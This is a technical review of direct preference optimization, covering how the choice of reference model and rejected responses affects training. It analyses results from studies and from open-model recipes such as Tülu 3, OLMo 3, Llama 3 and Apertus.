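The example overstates the clip's effect at realistic settings. The controlled comparison used β = 0.01, where the same pair has a weight of 0.495 with DPO and 0.502 with Hybrid-DPO. The clip has much effect only when margins reach tens or hundreds of nats. With a reference margin of −100 and a policy margin of −50, it raises the weight from 0.38 to 0.62. Differences in length easily produce such margins. If each token lowers the log-probability by about 1 nat, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one has a margin near −100, however good it is. Many of the 45% are probably just pairs with a longer chosen response.

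With the Llama 3 8B base model, the change alone raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 28.8 and the uncorrected score from 21.9 to 28.5. The simplest alternative, adding a small fine-tuning loss to DPO, gave 26.1 and 21.9. The change raised the uncorrected score more than the length-controlled one, which fits the suspicion about length.

The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a fuller recipe that uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and subtracts a further constant from the policy margin. With the same base model, this recipe scored 34.7, compared with 29.3 when the starting model was the reference. SimPO alone scored 30.7 and TR-DPO 31.8, both higher than the one-line change. Much of the full recipe's advantage therefore comes from a reference that needed its own training run, much as in Pre-DPO.

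A serious theoretical objection to the clip is that it changes the target. In the density-ratio reading, the policy should improve on the reference by a set amount, so the weight should fade at that point, even if the policy still favours the rejected response. Suppose sourced pairs have only two possible responses. The reference and the rejected source both give A a probability of 25%, and the chosen source gives it 60%. At β = 1, DPO recovers the 60% exactly, but minimizing the clipped loss gives 80%. The target also shifts for labelled pairs. In the first toy example of DPO, where the reference gives A 25% and judges prefer A in 73% of comparisons, the clipped loss gives A 68% instead of 48%. With three or more responses, the best margins for different pairs may be inconsistent with any single policy.

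The conflict is greatest when the reference meets the requirement of noise-contrastive estimation, which is to match the source of the rejected responses. Such a reference should, on average, give the rejected responses a higher probability than the chosen ones. By the standard of premature satisfaction, it is therefore wrong on most pairs, and the clip would remove its effect on those pairs.

Yuan and colleagues reply, in effect, that users get the policy's absolute probabilities, not the reference's. The policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in 60.4% of held-out pairs with Hybrid-DPO, against 55.9% with DPO. But a model generates text token by token rather than choosing between two finished answers, and a good long answer can reasonably be less likely than a poor short one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models trained with DPO without a reference ordered 70% of pairs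 correctly, against 61% with ordinary DPO, yet ordinary DPO led to better answers. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.005 also raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 70%, but the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 16.25 to 12.36.

At small β, the theoretical objection is also much weaker, because training stops long before the policy reaches either target. In these runs, the clip is best understood as giving more weight to pairs that the reference misorders. The method's inventors acknowledge that if a label is wrong and the reference orders the pair correctly, clipping strengthens the update in the wrong direction.

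### Measuring the match to the rejected responses

None of these experiments fits a reference model to the rejected responses or reports how far its references are from the source of those responses. Shao and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues come closest, since both examine reference margins. But a margin compares the chosen and rejected responses under one model, and doesn't measure how far that model is from the source of either. The uniform reference, for example, has a margin of zero on every pair but doesn't match the source of any of the responses.

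Measuring the match would cost almost nothing. Every DPO run already computes log π_ref(y_l|x), and its average over the data equals

−(entropy of π_l) − KL(π_l ‖ π_ref)

The entropy of the rejected source is the same whichever reference one uses, so the candidate with the highest average is the closest match.

The missing experiment is also simple. A developer would fine-tune a copy of the starting model on the rejected responses, use the copy only as the reference, and keep the starting policy and the pairs unchanged. The best test would use sourced pairs and several values of β, including 1, where the theory predicts the clearest difference. At β = 0.01 the optimum barely depends on the reference, so a null result there would mean little. The matched reference might well score lower on benchmarks, because its margins would mostly be negative and the gains from Pre-DPO and Hybrid-DPO came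 from raising reference margins.

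## Experiments that change the rejected responses

Replacing the rejected responses changes the mismatch factor, just as replacing the reference does. Most researchers who have replaced the rejected responses kept the starting model as the reference, as is usual. They disagree about how much the rejected responses matter. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the chosen responses compare with what the starting model could already write.

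### Changing one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, a Llama 3.1 model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five responses from various models and used a reward model to sort them into tiers (best, high, medium, low and worst). They then ran DPO with β = 0.1 on different combinations of tiers. The last column of the table averages their other four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and school mathematics.

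| Chosen / rejected tier | Mean reward scores | AlpacaEval 2 | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best / high | −0.9 / −3.2 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| Best / medium | −0.9 / −4.2 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best / low | −0.9 / −4.9 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best / worst | −0.9 / −8.5 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| High / worst | −3.2 / −8.5 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium / worst | −4.2 / −8.5 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
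| Low / worst | −4.9 / −8.5 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

Changing the rejected tier moved the AlpacaEval score by only 2.9 points when the best response was the chosen one, while changing the chosen tier moved it by 10.7 points when the worst response was the rejected one. Per point of reward score, changing the chosen response had about five times the effect. A wide gap between the two responses did not make up for a poor chosen one. Training on the best/high pairs gave a score 7.8 points higher than training on the low/worst pairs, even though the best/high pairs have a smaller gap (2.3 against 3.6).

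The asymmetry is much weaker on the other four benchmarks, where the rejected tier made a difference of 2.1 points and the chosen tier 2.9. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the AlpacaEval score stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 when only the rejected tier changed, but rose from 15.2 to 20.9 when the chosen tier changed. On that dataset, the chosen tier also mattered more for general knowledge and instruction following, the two tiers mattered equally for mathematics, and the rejected tier mattered slightly more for truthfulness.

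In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues tested the effect of the gap separately from the quality of the chosen responses. They built datasets with large and small gaps, then swapped the rejected responses between them and kept the chosen ones fixed. For chosen responses with a mean score of −2.98, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the AlpacaEval score from 31.6 to 33.0. For a second set with a mean of −3.56, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the AlpacaEval score from 28.4 to 29.2.

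Two of these four datasets have the same rejected responses, so we can compare the effect of different chosen responses. The dataset with the better chosen responses scored 31.6 and the other 28.4. This 3.2-point gap is about twice what the tier table would suggest for a difference of 0.6 in reward score, so the two sets of chosen responses probably differ in ways the reward model doesn't capture.

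Contrast with rejected responses from the current policy added little on AlpacaEval. Pan and colleagues reached 35.8 by fine-tuning the same model on the best-tier responses alone, and 37.6 by using DPO with those responses as the chosen ones and rejected responses from the current policy. This fits their analysis, in which this form of DPO is close to fine-tuning. On the other four benchmarks, the two procedures averaged 68.1 and 68.6, while DPO with worst-tier rejected responses averaged 71.2. On those benchmarks, then, the worst-tier responses, which did not come from the current policy, contributed about as much as the good responses did.

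### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits how well DPO can perform. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tests nearly the opposite idea on the same starting model. Its training pairs come from two small models of the same family, and the larger model's response is always the chosen one. The table compares the model that wrote the chosen responses with the model trained on them. The averages cover 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.

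| Training pairs | Chosen source: average / AlpacaEval | Trained model: average / AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 57.2 / 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 / 7.2 | 59.3 / 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 / 18.7 | 61.1 / 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 / 17.8 | 63.4 / 36.1 |
| Tülu 3's original preference data | | 63.0 / 32.8 |

In every case, the trained model scored higher on both measures than the model that wrote its chosen responses. Training on the best of the weak datasets also worked as well as training on Tülu 3's original data, for which GPT-4o picked the best answers from much larger models. On AlpacaEval, the trained model scored about twice as high as the model that wrote its chosen responses.

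A DPO-trained model can be more accurate than its chosen responses because the formula for sourced pairs, π_ref·(π_w/π_l)^(1/β), uses the chosen distribution π_w only in a ratio with the rejected distribution π_l. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the chosen source 60% and the rejected source 40%. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses would lower the model's accuracy to 60%. At β = 1, the DPO optimum is correct 84% of the time, because correct answers are 1.5 times as common in the chosen source as in the rejected one and wrong answers are two thirds as common. If the reference were instead the rejected source, the optimum would be correct exactly 60% of the time, so in that special case the chosen responses do set a ceiling.

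Real training extrapolates further than the formula justifies. In one controlled test, researchers counted the bold section headings in answers from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which averaged 5.9 per answer before training. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred answers with three headings to answers with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairing three-heading answers with each other left it at 6.1. The network had generalized from a preference for three headings over two to a preference for more headings, even though the data contained no answers with 81 headings and the density ratio for such answers is therefore zero divided by zero.

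Some of the benchmark gains have a more ordinary explanation, which is that the "weak" source of the chosen responses was better at mathematics than the starting model. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the starting model scores 31.2. This explanation fits the Llama pairs less well. Llama 3.2 3B scores slightly lower than the starting model on GSM8K, at 75.7 against 76.0, yet training on its pairs raised the score to 81.5.

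The strictest test used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own answers as the chosen responses and Llama 3.2 3B's as the rejected ones, so no chosen response could be better than what the model already wrote. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while fine-tuning on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 is small enough to be noise, although the scores in both controls fell, as the hypothesis predicts.

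The paper also has a proof for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier trained to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a less accurate teacher. Each update moves the student along the difference between the two teachers. That difference points partly toward the truth whenever the first teacher is more accurate, even if both are worse than the student. It also contains the teachers' mistakes, but when there are many dimensions, these are nearly unrelated to the student's own mistakes and do little harm at first. They accumulate as training continues, so the proof requires stopping early.

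### Whether both findings can hold

The two results are easier to reconcile by looking at the first steps of training than at the optimum. At the start, each pair has a weight of one half, so the first update is proportional to the average gradient of log π over the chosen responses minus the same average over the rejected ones. This average is zero over the model's own responses, so we can subtract it from both terms without changing the update. The update therefore moves the model toward whatever the chosen responses contain more of than its own responses do, and away from whatever the rejected responses contain more of than its own.

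In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, fine-tuning on the best responses accounts for nearly all of the rise in AlpacaEval from 12.7 to 36.5, so changing the tier of the rejected responses could make little further difference. In the delta learning runs, fine-tuning helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the starting one. Most of the improvement from the weaker pairs therefore had to come from training the policy away from the rejected responses, either directly or by offsetting the harmful effects of training it toward the chosen ones.

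*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also reports results for intermediate cases. The researchers trained the same starting model on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o score samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the score gap between chosen and rejected responses up to a gap of about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the starting model's own, but helped little after that.

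That levelling-off could explain why Pan and colleagues saw so little effect from the rejected tier, if all their gaps were already wide enough to reach it. This is hard to check because the two studies score quality on different scales and Pan and colleagues give no reward score for the starting model's own answers.

The findings about chosen quality look harder to reconcile, since in one study the benefit levels off and in the other it rises all the way to the best tier. Part of the difference comes from averaging. Pan and colleagues' largest effect is on AlpacaEval, and an 11-point change on one benchmark moves an average of 11 benchmarks by only one point.

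Two of the 21 pairings contradict any general claim that rejected responses matter little. Six runs used the same chosen responses, from the 72B model. Training made the model worse when the rejected responses came from the 32B or 14B model, but better when they came from any of the four smaller models.

So both findings can hold for the data that produced them. When the chosen responses are far better than the model's own and the rejected ones are clearly worse, improving the chosen responses helps more than changing the rejected ones. But the delta learning results contradict the ceiling, which Pan and colleagues did not test directly. To do so, they would have had to score the chosen responses on the benchmarks and check whether any trained model did better.

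### The model's own failures as rejected responses

A rejected response can also be closer to or further from what the model would write, whatever its quality. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, gave an early account of when a model's own samples help. They mostly used reinforcement learning, and compared samples from more and less recent versions of the policy. When the reward favoured very short answers, which the reference model seldom writes, more recent samples led to shorter answers sooner. When it favoured answers near the average length, recency made little difference. The advantage of recent samples grew when they shortened most of the responses in the preference data, making the data unlike the reference model's output.

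Those experiments changed the chosen and rejected responses together. Shao and colleagues also changed both when they replaced UltraFeedback's original responses with each model's own. DPO's scores on Arena-Hard rose from 27.7 to 42.4 for Llama 3, from 42.5 to 56.7 for Gemma 2 and from 48.5 to 59.0 for Mistral NeMo. The gains are large, but they also used a new reward model to pick the pairs, and the chosen responses may account for most of the improvement.

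*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the rejected ones. It trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reply to counselling clients who argue against changing a habit. A counsellor can fail such clients by confronting them or by giving up on the goal. When the rejected replies were examples of bad counselling that another model was asked to write, the trained model learned to rank about 80% of the pairs correctly, but its own replies did not change. Its replies did change when the model itself had produced the rejected replies.

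A likely reason is that the model almost never wrote anything like the scripted failures. Cutting a reply's probability from 10^−20 to 10^−40 widens the margin by 46 nats, which at their β of 0.5 is enough to bring the loss close to zero, but it frees almost no probability for better replies.

The same reasoning fits the difference between the two failures, confronting the client and giving up. Qwen3 8B confronted the client in 35% of its sampled replies and gave up in 8.5%. Training against confrontation changed its behaviour, but training against giving up had no clear effect. A judge model preferred the replies of the model trained against confrontation to the original's in 61% of cases for respecting the client's wishes, but in only 40% for keeping the conversation on its goal. Confronting replies tend to stay on the goal, so the rejected replies were also more persistent, and training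 reduced both confrontation and persistence. All three models became less persistent, though this measure is rough because trained human coders often disagreed about it.

Pan and colleagues tried a milder version, mixing in some of the starting model's own answers. With best-tier chosen and low-tier rejected responses, replacing 10% of the pairs raised AlpacaEval from 34.5 to 39.4, and replacing 20% gave 39.2. GSM8K rose by about a point and truthfulness fell by about two. With poorer chosen responses, replacing 10% gave an AlpacaEval score of 27.7. This is probably a gain of about one point, since the medium/worst pairs, whose mean chosen score matches this dataset's, gave 26.7. Pan and colleagues instead use a baseline of 25.8, which is the low/worst score from the tier experiment.

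This experiment comes closer than their others to testing the effect of matching the rejected responses to the reference, since the starting model is the reference. It is still not a clean test, because the model wrote eight answers to each selected prompt and only the one the reward model scored highest was kept, which gives a different distribution from ordinary samples. In their published algorithm, that answer also became the chosen response whenever it beat the existing one, although a note on their datasets describes the chosen responses as unchanged. More matching did not always raise the score, since DPO with every rejected response from the current policy reached 37.6, less than with the 10% mixture.

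Two experiments from October 2026 suggest that the rejected response's closeness to the chosen one can also matter. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), the task is to write book reviews in the manner of a particular customer. DPO scored 0.360 on word overlap with the customer's actual review when the rejected responses were other customers' real reviews, and 0.332 when they were written by a language model. Another customer's review probably isolates what is personal about the chosen one, while a machine-written review also differs from it in many other ways, which the policy can learn to detect instead.

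*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a different loss and tests mathematical reasoning, holding two correct solutions per problem fixed. Adding wrong solutions that were nearly right raised average accuracy by 2.0 points compared with adding none, while adding plainly invalid ones lowered it by 0.5. The 0.5-point drop could easily be noise, since the comparison used a single training seed. But the effects were larger on the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, which rose 3.9 points with the nearly right solutions and fell 4.0 points with the invalid ones.

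### Quality and distance change together

None of the DPO experiments above separates how bad a rejected response is from how far it lies from the reference. When Pan and colleagues move from the high tier to the worst tier, the reward score falls by 5.3 points, but the mixture of source models, the length, the style and the probability of the responses under the reference model probably change too. The delta learning pairs have the same problem, since a smaller Qwen model's responses are both worse and different. A flat result across tiers could mean that neither quality nor distance matters, or that their effects cancelled.

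The tiers are also only as good as the reward model. Pan and colleagues defend it by comparing it with a language-model judge. On 10,000 prompts where the two ranked responses differently, training on the reward model's choices gave better results. That makes it good for selecting data, but not necessarily a good measure of quality. If the reward model and AlpacaEval's judge both give high scores to the same style of answer, the chosen tier will look more important on AlpacaEval than elsewhere, as it did in the UltraFeedback runs.

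Distance is not hard to define. Tajwar and colleagues suggest measuring overlap by the average density of the preference data under the reference model. *P²-DPO* (2026), a method for models that read images, counts a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference exceeds a small threshold, whoever wrote it. (The paper adds that DPO's gradient vanishes for chosen responses the reference almost never gives, which, like Cha and Cho's similar claim, is not true at the start of training.)

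In small artificial problems, *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) adds bad actions at increasing distances from the policy while holding their reward constant, a control that the text experiments lack. A developer could apply a similar control to text by collecting several rejected candidates with equal reward scores for each prompt, then building one dataset from the candidates with the highest probabilities under the reference model and another from those with the lowest. The candidates would need similar lengths, because longer responses have lower probabilities whatever their source.

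### When the two responses are too alike

The safety experiment by Razin and colleagues suggests that a model's own responses are not always the best ones to reject. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge marked refusals as better than compliance, yet DPO cut the model's refusal rate by more than half. Gemma-2B-IT, trained in the same way on its own responses, went from refusing 80.5% of the prompts to refusing 54.8%.

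In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and a general reward model chose between them. Training then lowered the probability of one refusal to favour the other, and likelihood displacement moved probability from both toward compliance. Razin and colleagues found similar damage when they trained only on pairs of compliant answers. Training on human-labelled responses from a range of other models caused no displacement. The off-policy data were safer here, probably because each pair contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer.

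Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the problem. Let S_w be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen response, and S_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

The part of the update that favors the chosen response raises its probability roughly in proportion to the second term, while the part that penalizes the rejected response also lowers the chosen response's probability, roughly in proportion to the first. If S_w has length 10 and S_l has length 15 in the same direction, the score is 150 − 100 = 50, and the chosen response tends to lose probability. If the two are perpendicular, the score is −100, and the chosen response tends to gain probability.

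To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from five points in the score ranking. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring group they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss. Longer rejected responses tend to raise the score because their sums contain more terms, so they used a version that corrects for length when filtering.

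The filtering that prevented the drop in refusals kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more brought the drop back. Adding a fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less than filtering did.

The filter does not transfer well to general chat data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) applied it to UltraFeedback. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest filter scores lowered the two reported alignment scores from 9.4 to 8.1 and from 16.8 to 13.9, and removing half lowered them to 6.2 and 11.9. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' account, since they expected displacement to be harmless in many such settings. A chat prompt usually has many good answers, so probability lost by the chosen response can shift to another good one. That cannot happen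 when the chosen response is a refusal and the only alternative is to comply.

Displacement might also explain why two Qwen pairings made the trained model worse. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell in those runs, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* suggests that the model was learning to avoid answers better than its own. The falling probabilities alone can't establish this, because DPO often lowers them in runs that improve the model too.

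Other researchers have changed the loss and kept all the data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) presents SquaredPO, a method that replaces the KL penalty behind DPO with a different divergence. The experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 93,000 pairs of summaries. After one pass through the data, a significant portion of the chosen summaries had become much less probable under DPO, and the drops were smaller under SquaredPO.

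Part of the difficulty comes from the logarithm. A chosen response's log-probability can't rise above zero, but a rejected response's can fall without limit, so a model can always widen the margin by lowering the rejected response's log-probability. *Rethinking DPO* argues that the rejected term can dominate training because the same change in probability changes the logarithm much more when the probability is small.

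Pushing down an unlikely response can also shift probability from other responses to the most likely one, which Ren and Sutherland described in 2025 as squeezing. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the last one. A gradient step of size 1 on the token scores changes the probabilities to about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected token lost less than one percentage point, but the most likely token gained eight, mostly from the two tokens that were not rejected in any pair.

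A fine-tuning term can keep the likelihood of the chosen responses steady while training lowers that of the rejected ones. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combines such a term with a length-normalized form of DPO. During one run, the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed between −0.07 and 0.05 while that of the rejected ones fell to −14.2, so nearly the whole margin came from making the rejected responses less likely.

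## What published training recipes use as reference and contrast

Developers of released models rarely publish controlled experiments on the reference model or the rejected responses, but some document which ones they used. The leading closed laboratories publish little about either, so almost all of the evidence comes from open models. A good model is evidence that the choices in its recipe can work, but not that they caused its quality, because developers change the data, the starting model and much else between releases, and they seldom publish failed recipes.

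### From Zephyr to Tülu 3

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert credits the Zephyr-β model of October 2023 with starting the wide use of DPO. Its developers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and used the result as both the starting model and the reference for DPO. They ran DPO with β = 0.1 on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models.

For Meta's Llama 3 (2024), the reference model was probably a closer match to the models that produced the rejected responses. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes six rounds of training. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, sampled several answers per prompt, fine-tuned on the answers that scored best, and then ran DPO, again with β = 0.1. The best models from earlier rounds supplied most of the new preference data, so the rejected responses came mostly from models closely related to the one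 being trained. If each DPO run used that round's fine-tuned model as its reference, as is usual, Meta updated the reference every round.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used a single round for Tülu 3 (2024), with the fine-tuned model as the reference. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes how Ai2 made the pairs. Many models (22, according to the slide deck *from research to practice*) answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers for about $10,000. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen response, and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that adding responses from the model in training helped, so a small part of the rejected data came from the reference.

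The Tülu team compared loss functions and found that only a length-normalized version of DPO improved on the starting model overall. They used it with β = 5.

### Comparing β between recipes

Length-normalized DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains. The score becomes (β/|y|) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], so its β is on a different scale from ordinary DPO's. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts an ordinary β to a length-normalized one by multiplying it by a typical response length. For 1,000-token responses, Tülu 3's β of 5 is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.005.

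On this common scale, recipes differ widely. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models from a Japanese project, both trained using ordinary DPO with β = 0.5 and the fine-tuned starting model as the reference. For 1,000-token responses, this β is 100 times Tülu 3's. In the formula for sourced pairs, the exponent on the density ratio would be 2 at LLM-jp-4's β and 200 at Tülu 3's. Both settings appear in released models, which suggests that developers stop training well before the optimum, at least when β is small.

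### Rejected responses from other models

Ai2's OLMo 3 is the clearest case of taking chosen responses from a strong model and rejected responses from a weak one. According to *Olmo 3*, the Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, trained on 200,000 pairs, with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B, both in thinking mode. The reference was the fine-tuned OLMo model at the start of DPO, and the loss was length-normalized with β = 5. Tülu 3 used a large pool of models, but Ai2 did not do so for the Think models because few open models with visible reasoning were available.

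For the Instruct models, which answer without written reasoning, Ai2 combined pairs from the same two Qwen models with pairs that GPT-4.1 judged. At first, using a newer judge and newer models for the judged pairs brought no improvement over older preference data and sometimes made the trained model worse. Ai2 suspected that nearly all the models in the pool were now so good that their answers hardly differed in quality. The team then included answers from weak models in every set and always rejected the worst answer. In the Qwen pairs, the larger model wrote longer answers, and training made OLMo wordier. Ai2 therefore kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

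*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses the Instruct preference data on a model with a different architecture. Neither the chosen nor the rejected responses came from that model, and DPO was its last training stage.

In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained a Swiss open model. For the 70B version, they took prompts from OLMo 3's preference data and replaced the responses with new ones from a pool of 24 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. Qwen3 235B scored the new responses for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the best and worst response to each prompt formed a pair. They used the resulting 245,898 pairs for length-normalized DPO with β = 25, which is equivalent to about 0.025 in standard DPO for 1,000-token responses.

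### Rejected responses from the model itself

A second stage of Apertus training, online DPO, used the model's own responses. The current policy answered each prompt 12 times for the 8B version and 8 times for the 70B version. Qwen3.6 27B picked the best and worst answers, and the policy trained on that pair with β = 0.1. The 8B model needed no other preference data at this stage. When Xu and colleagues tried online DPO alone on the 70B model, its answers became short and brittle, so they ran it after the stage that used other models' responses.

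Even here, the match to the reference is only approximate. If the reference stays fixed, the policy moves away from it during training. The worst of 12 answers is also not a typical sample from any model.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports sampling responses before training. The fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them. The developers paired the best eligible answer with the worst of the others, and kept the pair only if the scores differed by at least 1.0. They also required the chosen response to have the longer final answer. Both responses come from the same model, but because the chosen one always has the longer final answer, the policy can learn to favor length as easily as quality.

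OLMo 2 1B is harder to classify because two papers describe its preference data differently. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes the preference pairs as on-policy for Ai2's own fine-tuned model. But *Olmo 3* says the OLMo 2 pipeline relies on a diverse pool of models, so the fine-tuned model's own responses probably made up only part of the data.

The table orders the best documented recipes by how closely the rejected responses match the reference.

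| Recipe | Chosen / rejected responses | β | Reference refreshed | Rejected responses from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Better / worse from UltraFeedback | 0.1 | No | No |
| OLMo 3 Think | Qwen3 32B / Qwen3 0.6B | 5, length-normalized | No | No |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, first stage | Best / worst from 24 models | 25, length-normalized | No | No |
| Tülu 3 | Best / lower-scoring from a pool | 5, length-normalized | No | A small part |
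| Llama 3 | Better / worse from recent Llama models | 0.1 | Probably every round | Approximately |
| Apertus 1.5, online stage | Best / worst of the policy's own | 0.1 | Probably once for the 70B, between stages | Approximately, early in training |

The recipes whose reference model closely matches the source of the rejected responses all use labelled pairs, where there is little theoretical reason to want a match. OLMo 3 Think, the purest example of sourced pairs, has no match. Developers seem to use a model's own responses to get feedback on its current behaviour, not to put the right density in the denominator.

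A recipe that works for one model also may not work for another. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), DPO on pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B changed the average scores of four small models by between −0.1 and +0.3 points. Training on OLMo 2 1B's preference data raised the average score of one of those models by 3.2 points.

### What OLMo 3 Think represents

With ordinary DPO at β = 1 and the fine-tuned OLMo model as the reference, the formula for sourced pairs gives OLMo 3 Think the optimum

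π(y|x) ∝ π_OLMo(y|x) · π_32B(y|x)/π_0.6B(y|x)

The resulting model is OLMo with extra weight on whatever Qwen3 32B writes more often than the small Qwen model, not a copy of Qwen3 32B. Patterns that the two Qwen models share cancel out, so OLMo's own patterns remain there.

Length normalization changes the result. Setting the normalized score equal to log[π_32B/π_0.6B] plus a constant, as in the earlier derivation, gives

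π(y|x) = π_OLMo(y|x) · [K(x) · π_32B(y|x)/π_0.6B(y|x)]^(|y|/β)

K(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponent now grows with the length of the response. At β = 5, it is 40 for a 200-token answer and 2,000 for a 10,000-token reasoning trace, so the formula is useful here only for the direction in which the probabilities shift.

Filtering the data also affects the ratio. Ai2 removed chosen responses in which the model claimed to be another company's, but did not filter the rejected responses. A claim to be Qwen can therefore appear only in rejected responses, and the formula gives it a probability of zero.

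Ai2's tests on a development version of the 7B model are more consistent with DPO tilting the reference model than with DPO imitating the chosen responses. Further fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2 and Qwen3 0.6B scored 35.1.

Results on individual benchmarks fit the formula less well. A crude calculation treats all correct answers to a benchmark's questions as one response and all wrong answers as another. At β = 1, it predicts that accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, should rise from 58.8% to about 95%. It rose only to 66.3%, as one would expect from a short run. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the calculation predicts a rise from 79.7% to 94%, because Qwen3 32B is much better at it than Qwen3 0.6B. The score instead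 fell to 75.2%, which early stopping can't explain. The network probably learned other differences between the two Qwen models that made it worse at following instructions.

### Preference optimization beside reinforcement learning

Many recipes now include reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. *Olmo 3* has the most direct comparison of this method with preference optimization. Ai2 trained its fine-tuned 7B Think model with each method alone and with both, then averaged each resulting model's scores on the same ten benchmarks.

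| Training after fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO therefore added 2.2 points even when reinforcement learning followed. These are single runs, and the reinforcement learning lasted only 1,000 steps. Ai2 later trained the 32B Think model for 2,300 steps, more than three times as long as in its first release, and found performance was still rising.

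DPO raised the 32B Instruct model's AIME 2024 score from 12.7 to 35.2, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.8. DPO also raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 chat score from 42.2 to 69.7, but reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8.

Apertus 1.5 used the opposite order, applying preference training (DPO) after reinforcement learning. DPO still raised the average score from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B model. The 70B model's chat score rose by 25.9 points and its mathematics score by 4.8. The share of degenerate outputs, such as broken text, fell from 10.6% to 3.3%. Xu and colleagues stopped the 8B model's reinforcement learning while its scores were still rising, so a longer run might have left less for DPO to improve.

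Other developers in 2026 have put preference training at various points:

- *Ministral 3* (2026) describes online DPO after reinforcement learning, to improve conversation. The developers removed the model's written reasoning before a reward model scored its answers.
- *Thomson* (2026) reports two DPO stages before reinforcement learning, the second starting from the first stage's model. The developers skipped a separate fine-tuning stage because it quickly damaged general abilities.
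- Angarano, Bertolotti and colleagues placed DPO between two stages of reinforcement learning for Domyn-Small, a 10-billion-parameter reasoning model.
- *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a stage after fine-tuning that uses a variant of DPO, followed by averaging the parameters of several checkpoints.

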